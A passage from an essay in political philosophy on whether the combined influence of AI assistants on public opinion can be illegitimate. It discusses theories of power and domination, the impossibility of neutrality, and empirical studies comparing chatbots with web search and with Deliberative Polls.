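4. Large, unaccountable influence of this kind is illegitimate even when its holder uses it well.
5. Therefore, the combined influence can be illegitimate although no single part of it is.

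Premise 1 is true of the tariff answer, which passed the test for a single conversation. An answer that failed that test would be open to a simpler objection. The other premises need more support.

### What the test for one conversation leaves out

Suppose two companies offer identical assistants, one to 1,000 users and the other to 100 million, and both assistants answer the tariff question in the same words. The test for a single conversation gives both answers the same result, because they are equally true, relevant and easy to reject. But only the larger company could plausibly affect a national election.

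Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about power: what its holder uses it for, how they use it, and who has the right to hold it. The test for a single conversation covers what an assistant does to its user and how, but not who has the right to influence a whole electorate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the question of who has the right to hold power comes before the question of fairness, because people who discuss only whether a decision-maker is fair have already accepted its power. They write about automated decisions such as those on bail and job applications, whereas an assistant's answer decides nothing about its reader. But they define power broadly, as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, and a company exercises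 such power when it decides how an assistant should treat political subjects.

People outside a conversation may also have a complaint that the user lacks. Lazar argues that when an unauthorised official makes a well-justified decision, the person who receives it often has no valid complaint, but the rest of the community does, because it has a right to determine who exercises power and how. Similarly, a user could be content with the tariff answer while a neighbour who has never used an assistant objects to one company's influence on the vote.

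A critic could add a condition to the test, so that an answer fails if it comes from a company with too much influence. Every answer from a dominant assistant would then be illegitimate, and premise 1 would be false. This would make little practical difference, because nobody could find the fault by reading a conversation.

### Whether permissible parts make a permissible whole

Even if each conversation is permissible on its own, all of them together might not be. Voting is a simple example. Anyone may cast one ballot, but a person who casts a thousand is cheating, even though each ballot looks like an honest one.

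The best-known argument against judging acts one at a time comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but the turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these the Harmless Torturers and argues that each acts just as wrongly as before, because each knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

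Philosophers still disagree about this explanation. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the underlying puzzle. A theory that judges acts by their results seems unable to condemn an act that makes no difference, even when many such acts together are disastrous. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, reviews the objections to Parfit's answer. One is that Parfit needs to identify the set of acts that does the most good or the least harm, yet assumes that adding or removing any one act would make no difference. Another is that it is unclear why belonging to a harmful set should make a harmless act wrong. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends Parfit on the second point, arguing that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if taking part has no moral weight of its own.

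Most of this dispute concerns many people who each act once, so it doesn't apply to a single company that is behind all of its assistant's conversations. The closest parallel is the torturers' old method, in which one person turns the switch a thousand times and is plainly responsible for the total. Spiekermann makes a similar point about carbon emissions. A short drive may have no perceptible effect, but we can judge a driver's emissions over a whole year. Likewise, we can judge a company's decision to release a model with a known slant rather than each answer the model gives.

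Elections also avoid the puzzle about effects too small to feel. A torture victim may be unable to say which turn of the switch made the pain worse, but officials count votes, and at some point one more vote changes the winner.

Several companies whose assistants share a slight slant are more like the Harmless Torturers, because each could say that the result would be much the same without its own assistant. Parfit's principle would apply to them only if each company knew the facts and believed that enough of the others would keep the same slant. Published tests of political slant make it harder for companies to claim that they did not know about the slant.

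Unlike the severe pain in Parfit's torture cases, a change in public opinion isn't bad in itself, since accurate information may rightly cause one. Parfit's cases show that acts can be wrong together even when each seems harmless, but they can't show that the combined influence of assistants is wrong. A wrong also doesn't have to be a harm. Nefsky, who also writes about such cases, notes that it can matter a great deal which candidate wins an election even if neither result would cause more harm than the other. In the argument about assistants, the supposed wrong is an unequal distribution of power.

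### One librarian at every desk

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Software tends to concentrate this power. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which gave the head of the company that makes it a way to influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, no individual could have done that without going through legislatures or courts. Lazar adds that modest effects on individuals can add up to significant power when one party controls enough of those effects. For example, a platform's decision to promote one person's post matters little, but its rules for promoting posts can decisively affect public debate.

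To test whether assistants create this kind of power, imagine a country with a million library desks, each staffed by an independent librarian who answers questions about the tariff. The librarians' slants mostly cancel, like the errors of the million friends. The government then replaces them all with copies of the best librarian in the country. The average answer may improve, but any slant this librarian has now appears at every desk.

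So far, nobody has gained much power. The copies influence people in the same direction, but so would a million separate librarians who had all learned at the same school to put prices first. A director would gain power if they could rewrite the copies' instructions overnight. This case strains premise 3, because a common source does not give anyone power unless someone can control it.

Companies have this control over their assistants. A single line in the instructions for Grok's "Explain this post" feature accounted for most of its slant on abortion, and X could have deleted that line at any time. Owners have also used such control for their own benefit. *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) cites a report that Elon Musk had X's engineers change its algorithms in 2023 to promote his posts to all users.

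A critic might accept all this but reply that the effect is too small to matter. The evidence on ordinary use suggests a net shift of between 0 and 0.12 percentage points in an election, which would mean at most 180,000 of 150 million voters switching sides.

Parfit argues that we shouldn't ignore a very small chance if it affects very many people or occurs very many times. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about other people, because the result affects the whole country.

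The same estimate gives a rough idea of what an assistant could do. About 11 million people vote in Florida in a presidential election, so the net shift of 0.08 points in the earlier example would mean that about 8,800 of them switched sides, changing the margin there by about 17,600 votes. If a one-vote change in the margin has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the presidency, and all margins in this range are about equally likely, a 17,600-vote change has about a 1 in 5,700 chance. This applies only to a large, closely contested state. Smaller elections can be decided by far fewer votes.

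This reply depends on there being some effect. If the true shift is zero, the company has no actual influence on the vote, though it may be able to gain some by changing the assistant.

Competition might also limit a company's power, because it reduces each company's share of users and gives people alternatives. But most companies' models lean in the same direction, so competition currently does little to cancel their slants. Competition is also better at correcting faults that users can see. People may leave an assistant that is slow or often wrong, but they can't easily tell that its answers on tariffs usually discuss prices first.

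If two equally popular assistants had opposite slants, their effects on public opinion could cancel out, but the people who ran them would still have far more influence on it than other citizens. Competition therefore weakens premise 3 but does not refute it.

### Why good use may not be enough

Premise 4 is the most disputed, because people seldom complain about power that someone uses well. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives one reason to complain. In his view, an agent who has the power to interfere in people's choices more or less at will dominates them, even without using it. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission. Interference includes deceiving people about their options or manipulating how they understand them. A company that could have its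 assistant mislead voters about a candidate might therefore dominate them even if every answer were honest.

Pettit's theory fits a slight slant less well. An answer that passes the test for a single conversation probably does not deceive or manipulate anyone, so a million such answers may involve no interference. The theory applies better to the company's power to do something worse. Even then, Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable only when it threatens basic liberties, such as communicating with others or managing one's own affairs. He also accepts that social norms and the prospect of losing other people's respect can sometimes restrain the powerful without a law. The fear of losing users could restrain a company in the same way, but only if someone would be likely to discover a slant.

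Equal influence is the democratic ideal that citizens have equal opportunity to affect political decisions. Its main defender is the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who set it out in *Rule Over None II* (2014). The ideal covers both voting rights and informal means of influence, such as the money and free time that help people win others' votes. Brown quotes Kolodny's summary that "influence is influence, whether formal or informal". If one person could manipulate how everyone else voted, giving everyone one vote would not make them political equals.

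Brown applies this ideal to the recommender systems that choose posts for social media feeds, which give some speakers far larger audiences than others. Brown cites an analysis of Twitter in which the top 1% of users received more attention than the other 99% combined. Brown argues that two people should have the same chance of being heard if they are equally keen to speak and audiences would be equally willing to hear them. As a practical step, platforms could guarantee each verified account a minimum audience, such as 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week.

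A feed divides attention among many speakers, while an assistant gives its user one text, so there is no obvious way to guarantee each citizen a minimum share of the user's attention. With assistants, the people with unequal influence are those who write the guidelines and standing instructions. People mostly use assistants for work and practical matters, so an assistant's popularity is poor evidence that users wanted its political emphasis. This weakens the reply that those who write the instructions earned their audience by making a good product.

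Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, discusses shared frameworks, such as customs and values, that shape everyone's lives. If some people have more opportunity than others to influence a framework, Kolodny suggests, the natural remedy is to give everyone equal influence over it. This remedy could work for assistants, where it would mean giving the public a say in the rules for political answers, not equal space within the answers.

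Using Kolodny's theory here raises difficulties. He holds that only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, so a company can't be anyone's superior. Its chief executive can be, as the example of Musk suggests, but if hundreds of employees shape an assistant and none has the final say, it is hard to identify a superior. According to Pettit, Kolodny also thinks that subordination exists only if the people involved are in some way aware of the unequal power, so a slant that nobody noticed might not subordinate anyone. More fundamentally, Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, questions whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves.

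Lazar's argument applies most directly to power that someone uses well. He argues that any power over others is in tension with individual liberty, equality and a community's ability to govern itself. Good results can outweigh these objections without removing them. Using power wisely doesn't give anyone the right to it, because that right has to come from the community. Lazar argues that even if a state always made justified decisions, it could not be legitimate if its citizens had no way to check whether it was following proper procedures or had the authority to act.

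But an assistant can't force people to obey, as a state can. Lazar's standards are strictest where the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, which he defines as setting and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. He thinks social media companies govern people by determining what information they see. It is less clear that a company governs someone when its assistant answers a question they chose to ask. If it doesn't, the standards are looser but still apply.

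None of these theories shows that influence is illegitimate merely because it is large. Premise 4 is most plausible if "unaccountable" is the important word. On that reading, the people whose politics an assistant affects should be able to find out what it is doing and challenge it.

### Choice and precedent

A company's influence might seem legitimate because users choose its assistant, especially as they can leave at any time. Being able to leave does matter. Pettit reports that Kolodny considers unequal power less objectionable if people can readily escape it, and switching assistants is much easier than moving to another country.

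However, Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent often fails to justify automated systems, because people don't understand them or can't avoid them. The same is partly true of assistants, since people can't agree to a slant they don't know about, and many read AI summaries above their search results without having asked for them. Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against mistaking public trust for legitimacy, since Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light.

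A more serious limitation is that even well-informed consent covers only the person who gives it. A voter who stops using an assistant will still live under the government that its remaining users help to elect. If a neighbour objects to one company's influence on the result, the fact that the company's users are happy with it does not answer the objection.

A stronger objection is that newspapers and teachers also influence many people's opinions, and few would call this illegitimate. The objection is easier to answer for teachers, who differ from one another, much like the independent librarians, so their slants partly cancel. A national curriculum gives them a common source, but in a democracy voters can replace the government responsible for it.

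Suppose that most voters read the same newspaper, which puts prices first whenever it reports on the tariff. Its owner has at least as much influence as a company with a popular assistant. Many people would still defend the paper's right to choose its own emphasis, which gives some reason to doubt premise 4.

Brown considers a similar defence of social media companies. Two philosophers, both called Andrew Cohen, compare platforms to shopping malls, whose owners may decide which political messages to allow. Brown replies that an owner's rights depend on what the space does for the public, which is why a café owner may not turn people away because of their race. The Cohens also argue that speakers can go elsewhere. Brown compares this to banning someone from the busiest square in town and offering them an empty park on the outskirts.

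These replies work better for platforms than for assistants. A platform carries other people's speech, so excluding a speaker can silence them. An assistant, like a newspaper, produces its own text, and nobody has a general right to appear in it.

The better reply to the newspaper case is that a newspaper's slant is public. All its readers see the same front page, so a rival paper or a politician can point to the emphasis on prices and argue against it. An assistant answers in private and words its answers differently for each user, so someone who objects to one answer doesn't know what a million other people were told. A newspaper read by most voters is therefore more accountable than an equally popular assistant, even if the newspaper's slant is stronger.

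The precedent may also be open to objection. Brown quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called it "a genuine problem" that ordinary people without access to great newspapers or television have little chance to be heard. Dworkin wanted to give such people more of a voice without censoring anyone else. Someone who agrees with Dworkin could say that the newspaper's position is also unjust and that people have merely become used to it.

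### When nobody intends a slant

The emphasis in the tariff answer may be an accident of training. If so, nobody decided that readers should oppose the tariff, and it may seem wrong to accuse the company of exercising power. This is another difficulty for premise 4, since an accidental slant may look more like a product defect than an abuse of power.

Whether a company is to blame for a slant in its assistant depends more on what it knew than on what it intended. Parfit describes fishermen who each catch as much as they can from a large lake. None of them intends to empty it, and each has only a trivial effect on any other fisherman's catch, but after a few seasons they can't feed their families. Parfit thinks they act wrongly if they know the combined effect of their catches. By this standard, a company might be blameless for a slant that nobody had discovered. The company would be harder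 to excuse if outsiders had published evidence of the slant, or if it had never looked for one.

Pettit also holds that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere with others doesn't really have the power to do so. A company may not know that its assistant's answers are slanted, but it certainly knows that it can change them. An accidental slant therefore isn't an exercise of domination, but it doesn't show that the company lacks the power to dominate.

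### A company that never slants its answers

A company could have the power to slant every political answer its AI assistant gives, yet never use it. This case poses a problem for the argument's conclusion, which concerns the combined influence of many small nudges, because there are no nudges to add up. Any complaint must be about the company having that power.

Pettit would object if only the company's good will prevented it from misleading people. He distinguishes having such power from the possibility of gaining it. A company with a hundred million users already has this power, whether or not it is likely to use it, while a start-up with no users doesn't dominate anyone now, even though it might one day have as many.

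Lazar's view of liberty is less demanding. He thinks people should have protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, but that eliminating every chance of interference is neither possible nor desirable. On this view, the more likely the company is to abuse its position, the more worrying that position is. A firm with a long record of fair answers and strong internal controls would be less worrying than one whose owner often intervened.

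Lazar's view is easier to apply, because many people have power to harm others that they don't use. A pharmacist could poison a customer, but we don't usually think of pharmacists as dominating the public, mainly because the law and the risk of being caught restrain them. For an assistant, too, the practical question is how likely someone would be to notice and correct an abuse.

### Wrongdoing, injustice and oversight

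The conclusion that an assistant's combined influence "can be illegitimate" could mean that someone did wrong, that the arrangement is unjust, or that the company owes the public some form of oversight. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one without the others.

To show that someone did wrong, a critic has to identify a person or company that knew about the influence, or should have known, and could have acted differently. But an arrangement can be unjust even if no one did wrong. A company's position could give a few people far more influence than their fellow citizens even if everyone at the company acted in good faith. Kolodny would add that if an arrangement is objectionable, some individual must have a complaint about it on their own behalf. Here, that could be any citizen with less opportunity to influence public opinion.

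The argument for oversight needs the least evidence, because it requires only that a company's influence could be large and that the public can't currently check it. The table shows how all three ideas apply to the cases.

| Case | What it strains | Did someone do wrong? | Is the arrangement unjust? | Does the company or owner owe oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million independent librarians | Nothing, since premise 3 does not apply | No | No | No |
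| One librarian copied to every desk | Premise 3 | No, if the answers are honest | Possibly, if one director controls the copies | Yes, if a director controls the copies |
| A newspaper read by most voters | Premise 4 | No | Disputed | Little, since anyone can read it |
| A slant nobody intended | Premise 4 | Only if the company knew or failed to check | Possibly | Yes |
| A company that never slants its answers | The conclusion | No | Yes for Pettit, if nothing checks its power | Yes, to confirm that it never does |

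Lazar's account of explanation supports the case for oversight. He argues that power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen can find out whether its holder is using it properly and has the authority to do so. In his example, a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to fine people for littering, and keeps no record of its choice. None of them can prove that they have the authority to issue fines, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them that authority.

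Where each decision has modest stakes but the total stakes are high, Lazar thinks it is more urgent to explain how the system works as a whole than to explain each decision. The argument therefore doesn't require a company to explain every answer. Knowing why one reader's tariff answer began with prices would be of little use to the public. It would be more useful to know how often the assistant's answers begin that way and what guidelines it follows.

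Oversight may also be the best response to a slant that several companies share. The philosopher Elizabeth Kahn argues that when many uncoordinated actions result in serious harms, individuals have a duty to avoid adding to those harms for now and to work towards institutions that reliably prevent them in the long run. If the same reasoning applies to companies, each should correct its own slant where it can and support common rules, even if its own contribution is small.

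Oversight also creates a danger, because a government that could order changes to an assistant's political answers would gain the same power that makes the company's position objectionable, backed by the force of law. Rules that let independent researchers test assistants and publish the results would carry much less of this risk than rules requiring official approval of the answers.

If companies avoided the problem by making their assistants refuse all political questions, they could make political influence less equal. A citizen with no staff or money could use an assistant to understand a long bill and write to a representative about it, and wealthy people and companies can already pay for this kind of help. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal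 public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account.

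## Accurate information, deliberation and the question of a neutral baseline

An assistant that refused political questions would leave its users knowing less, which raises a serious objection to the whole argument. Suppose a million voters learn from an assistant that a tariff has raised the price of washing machines, and 5,000 of them turn against the tariff for that reason. They have learned something true and changed their minds, as voters should. Forbidding such shifts would favour whichever side gains when people don't know the tariff's effect on prices.

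The objection is strongest when public opinion rests on a mistake. If most people underestimate what a tariff costs, even a fair assistant will reduce support for it, and one that caused no net shift would be informing people badly. So a net shift doesn't prove that an assistant is slanted. But the objection assumes that people learn true things from assistants, and that they change their minds because of the facts rather than the way someone selected them.

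### What people learn from an assistant

The first assumption has good support. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or one of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

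Doing research widened the gap between people's belief in true statements and their belief in false ones by 0.26 (interval 0.19 to 0.32). These figures are on the statistical model's scale, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. The gain was 0.02 larger with AI than with search, and people using AI finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for those using search.

The two tools may still differ somewhat. The interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which extends beyond the range of −0.05 to 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The gain from AI could therefore have been smaller than the gain from search by about a third of the average gain, or larger by half of it.

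In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side using only accurate information. Neither instruction measurably changed what people learned. This is compatible with the large effects found in persuasion experiments, because a person can change their mind about whether to limit immigration without changing their estimate of how many migrants arrived. Also, because the side was random, shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out in the averages.

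Any such experiment needs a list of statements to treat as true, and even a careful list contains doubtful items. The list used here includes the statement that renewables provide half of the UK's energy, but they provide about half of its electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. A participant who discovered this and lowered their rating would have scored as less informed. A few such items don't undermine the comparison between AI and search, because both groups rated the same statements, but they show how much a claim that people "moved towards the truth" depends on whoever wrote the list.

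American experiments have had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly gave people ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and mostly about as much as Google users. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot with a digital voter guide during California's 2024 referendums. The chatbot, which drew on the official guide, helped voters answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. However, Jaidka and Furniturewala warn in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

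### Compared with what?

In Luettgau and colleagues' first trial, researching a topic changed people's opinions as well as their knowledge. Their views shifted in a progressive direction by 0.23 on the topics they had researched, compared with the topics they hadn't. But this shift was only 0.02 larger with AI than with search (interval −0.12 to 0.16). A critic could use the unresearched topics as the baseline and report that using AI moves people to the left, while a company could use search as the baseline and report from the same data that its assistant has no detectable political effect.

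The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose people's average support for the tariff is 46 on a 100-point scale after they ask an assistant about it. The table compares that average with three invented baselines.

| Baseline | Average support for the tariff | The assistant's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50 | 4 points against the tariff |
| A web search | 44 | 2 points in favour |
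| The opinion of economists | 30 | 16 points in favour |

The assistant's answers are identical in all three rows. The right baseline for measuring the company's effect on public opinion is what its users would otherwise have done, which is usually a mixture. If 60% of them would have searched the web and 40% would have looked up nothing, their average support without the assistant would have been 0.6 × 44 + 0.4 × 50 = 46.4, so the assistant lowered support by only 0.4 points.

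Comparing assistants with this baseline can show a change but not whether the change is fair, because the alternatives are slanted too. Jaidka and Furniturewala found more partisan bias in Google News than in the news ChatGPT supplied. GPT-4o's historical summaries made readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but that comparison alone doesn't show which was closer to neutral. Search is also becoming a less independent baseline as search engines add AI summaries to their results.

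Expert opinion and the median voter, the person in the middle of the political range, are instead standards for where opinion should end up, or at least where an assistant should aim. Economists' estimates are a sensible standard for how much a tariff raises prices, but economists have no special authority on how many factory jobs would justify the increase. Using their overall view of the tariff as a baseline therefore mixes a factual standard with a value judgement.

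Using the median voter as the standard avoids giving experts the final say, but it would make an assistant look biased whenever it taught people an unpopular truth. The standard also differs between countries and changes over time. If an assistant shifted the whole population by 2 points, the median voter would shift too, and the assistant would appear close to the centre in the next audit.

An assistant that draws everyone towards one political position moves people in different directions, depending on their starting views. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Burn-Murdoch, Financial Times, March 2026) reported that all the main chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. On average, Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right. If this is correct, the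 same assistant would move a left-leaning population to the right and a very conservative one to the left. A reply in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable".

### Why full neutrality is impossible

An assistant that was simply neutral would make the choice of baseline much less important. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no assistant can achieve it:

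- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully check whether an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
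- Models learn from text and ratings that people produced, and these contain biases.

These arguments vary in strength. Something can be neutral even if its neutrality is hard to check. The argument about moderate views is harder to answer, because an assistant that always gave the middle position on the tariff would be taking sides against both free traders and committed protectionists. Fisher and colleagues also accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the reasons for a rule don't assume that one way of life is better than another.

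They add that a model's answers vary at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give biased answers in individual cases. This is the least worrying kind of failure for a whole population, because random biases across millions of conversations mostly cancel out.

Full neutrality is impossible, but some answers are less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single answer, three concern a whole system, and one concerns all the systems people use. The table applies them to the tariff.

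| Approximation | What the voter gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The voter learns nothing |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as what a tariff is | The answer can frustrate users, and even a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable views of the tariff | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as credible as strong ones |
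| Output transparency | An answer with a label describing its bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | The answer ignores the voter's own circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the voter's own politics | It can reinforce what the voter already believes |
| System transparency | Published information about the assistant's biases | People can be influenced by a bias they know about |
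| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different slants | Contradictory answers can confuse people, and most models currently lean the same way |

Some of these methods look different when judged by their effect on a population. Uniform neutrality, which sounds fairest, gives every user the same answer, so any slant in that answer reaches all of them with no opposing slant to offset it. Reflective neutrality could leave the average opinion unchanged while the parties move further apart. Reasonable pluralism comes closest to solving the problem with the tariff answer because it properly considers the factory jobs, but the answer still has to present one argument first.

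Fisher and colleagues also tested how models handle different kinds of questions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8% of its answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, and its labels matched human checkers' labels only 75% of the time, so its high score may be unreliable.

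The same test included 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to which the researchers wanted plain answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several points of view on 68.8% of them. Whether this was fair or evasive depends on whether human rights are a settled matter, and nobody can determine that from a definition of neutrality. According to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, American federal agencies may buy only AI that is both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Governments therefore face the same difficulty, because these two requirements conflict whenever the evidence favours one side.

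### Deliberation as a standard

People who disagree about where opinion should end up might still agree on a good way of changing it. DeliberationBench, the test by Hewitt and colleagues, builds on this idea by comparing an assistant's influence with that of a Deliberative Poll. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Fishkin distinguishes this from merely acquiring information because participants also hear the arguments for and against a proposal.

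The best-known example is America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five major issues. Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26 proposals. By the end, they had moved closer on 22 of them, 19 by a statistically significant amount (Stanford News, 2021).

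Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting, such as whether to impose a wealth tax or require photo identification to vote. The other 36 concern how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific, assigned each one topic, and asked them to rate a handful of proposals on it from 0 to 10. Three quarters of the participants then discussed the topic with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest, the control group, talked about travel with the same models. The only standing instruction in the political conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker, so the models were not instructed to persuade. An editable first message asked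 the model to be a "discussion partner". The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants then rated the proposals again.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out, and some people would have given a slightly different rating the second time anyway.

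For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain it through conversations with a model. An association this strong would arise by chance 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% of the time for those about chatbots. The control group had no such association, so something in the discussion of the topic itself must have produced it.

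The models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views, although participants liked some much better than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. The similarity in influence fits other evidence that models share a slant. But with six models and twelve topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.

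Deliberation and AI conversations had different effects on disagreement, as the table shows.

| | Deliberative Polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people talked with | Other citizens and competing experts | One model |
| Spread of views (standard deviation) | Fell by 0.13 points | Rose by 0.11 (politics) and 0.10 (chatbots) |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Fell by 0.31 points | No clear change (+0.03) |

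People's views were spread significantly more widely after the conversation than before it, but the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The evidence that the models failed to bring people together is therefore stronger than the evidence that they drove people apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which a citizen with opposing views is less likely to do, but did not test this explanation.

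### How good a standard deliberation is

DeliberationBench is appealing mainly because its standard comes from a process of deliberation rather than a view about which way opinions should move. A free trader and a protectionist are unlikely to agree on how far support for a tariff should fall, but both might accept the conclusions of a representative group that had heard both sides. Hewitt and colleagues treat agreement with those conclusions as initial evidence of good influence, but they don't want companies to train models to match them.

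The process still involves choices that could favour one side. Experts select the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do so from a "view from nowhere". The experts and the models may have learned from similar sources. If so, both could move people in the same direction because they share a bias, and this would count as a success in the test.

Poll results also become outdated. The researchers left out immigration, for instance, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. PolicyEd (2022) notes that participants in America in One Room eventually returned to their old views, so an assistant could match what they thought on the last day of the event but not what they thought a year later. All the participants in the polls and the experiment were American, and other political traditions may not share the ideal of deliberation, which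 comes from Western liberal democracy.

A positive correlation between an assistant's effects on opinion and those of deliberation also does not rule out a steady slant, which matters especially when the slant is shared. Suppose deliberation raises support for three left-wing proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points, and an assistant raises it by 3, 4 and 5. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, although the assistant moves people 2 points further to the left on every proposal. To detect such a slant, an auditor would also have to measure the gaps and check whether they mostly favour the same side.

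Even if every change matched in size and direction, we wouldn't know whether people had changed their minds for the same reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites the political scientist Michael Neblo, who argues that the case for deliberation depends on people changing their minds in the right way, for instance because someone gave them a reason. In America in One Room, part of the change seems to have come from meeting people whom a policy would affect. A conversation with a model can't provide that experience. A reader could also reach the same opinion by trusting the first fact in an answer, without weighing anything.

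Some critics doubt that deliberation is the right model of democracy. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI pays too much attention to deliberation and randomly selected assemblies, and too little to the lasting groups through which citizens act together. A weekend discussion among strangers shows little about how an assistant affects a trade union or political party over several years.

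Despite these faults, Deliberative Polls are a better standard than the median voter for judging whether a shift reflects learning, because they allow for the public being mistaken. They are most useful for finding proposals on which an assistant moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation. Auditors can then read the assistant's answers on those proposals. The difference doesn't prove that the assistant is at fault, since it may have supplied a fact that the briefing materials lacked. Hewitt and colleagues consider a difference especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model.

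### Whether truth answers the complaint about power

A citizen might complain that an assistant's influence leaves voters with worse beliefs, or that one company has too much say in what they believe. The truth objection is a good reply to the first complaint, but it is less clear whether it answers the second. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the AI research centre CHAI, explains that computer scientists usually judge arguments by whether they lead to true beliefs. Democratic theorists also ask who controls which evidence people see and how it is framed.

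Accuracy limits the company's control but doesn't remove it. Suppose an answer that begins with prices lowers support for the tariff by 2 points, and an equally accurate one that begins with factory jobs raises it by 2 points. The direction of the shift then depends on which answer the company's assistant gives. When a question has only one honest answer, such as who won an election, the company has almost nothing to decide. Any honest source would have changed people's minds in the same way, so someone who objects to the change is objecting to the fact itself.

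A net shift can therefore combine a part that any competent and honest source would have caused with a part that results from a particular assistant's choices. Only the second gives the company power over opinion. If web search can stand in for other honest sources, Luettgau and colleagues' trial suggests that the second part was small. Research moved opinions by 0.23, and using AI instead of web search added only 0.02. However, the trial covered only four topics and three models from 2024.

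More accurate beliefs can also come with less equal influence. The writer Dan Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts to the public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Roper welcomes this change, but someone committed to equal influence might not, even if it led to better policies.

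Informing people leaves them free to decide how to vote, so this worry is weaker than it first appears. An economist who convinces a million voters with price data they can check takes no power from them. The worry is more serious when voters can't see that someone has chosen which experts to quote or which of their findings to put first.

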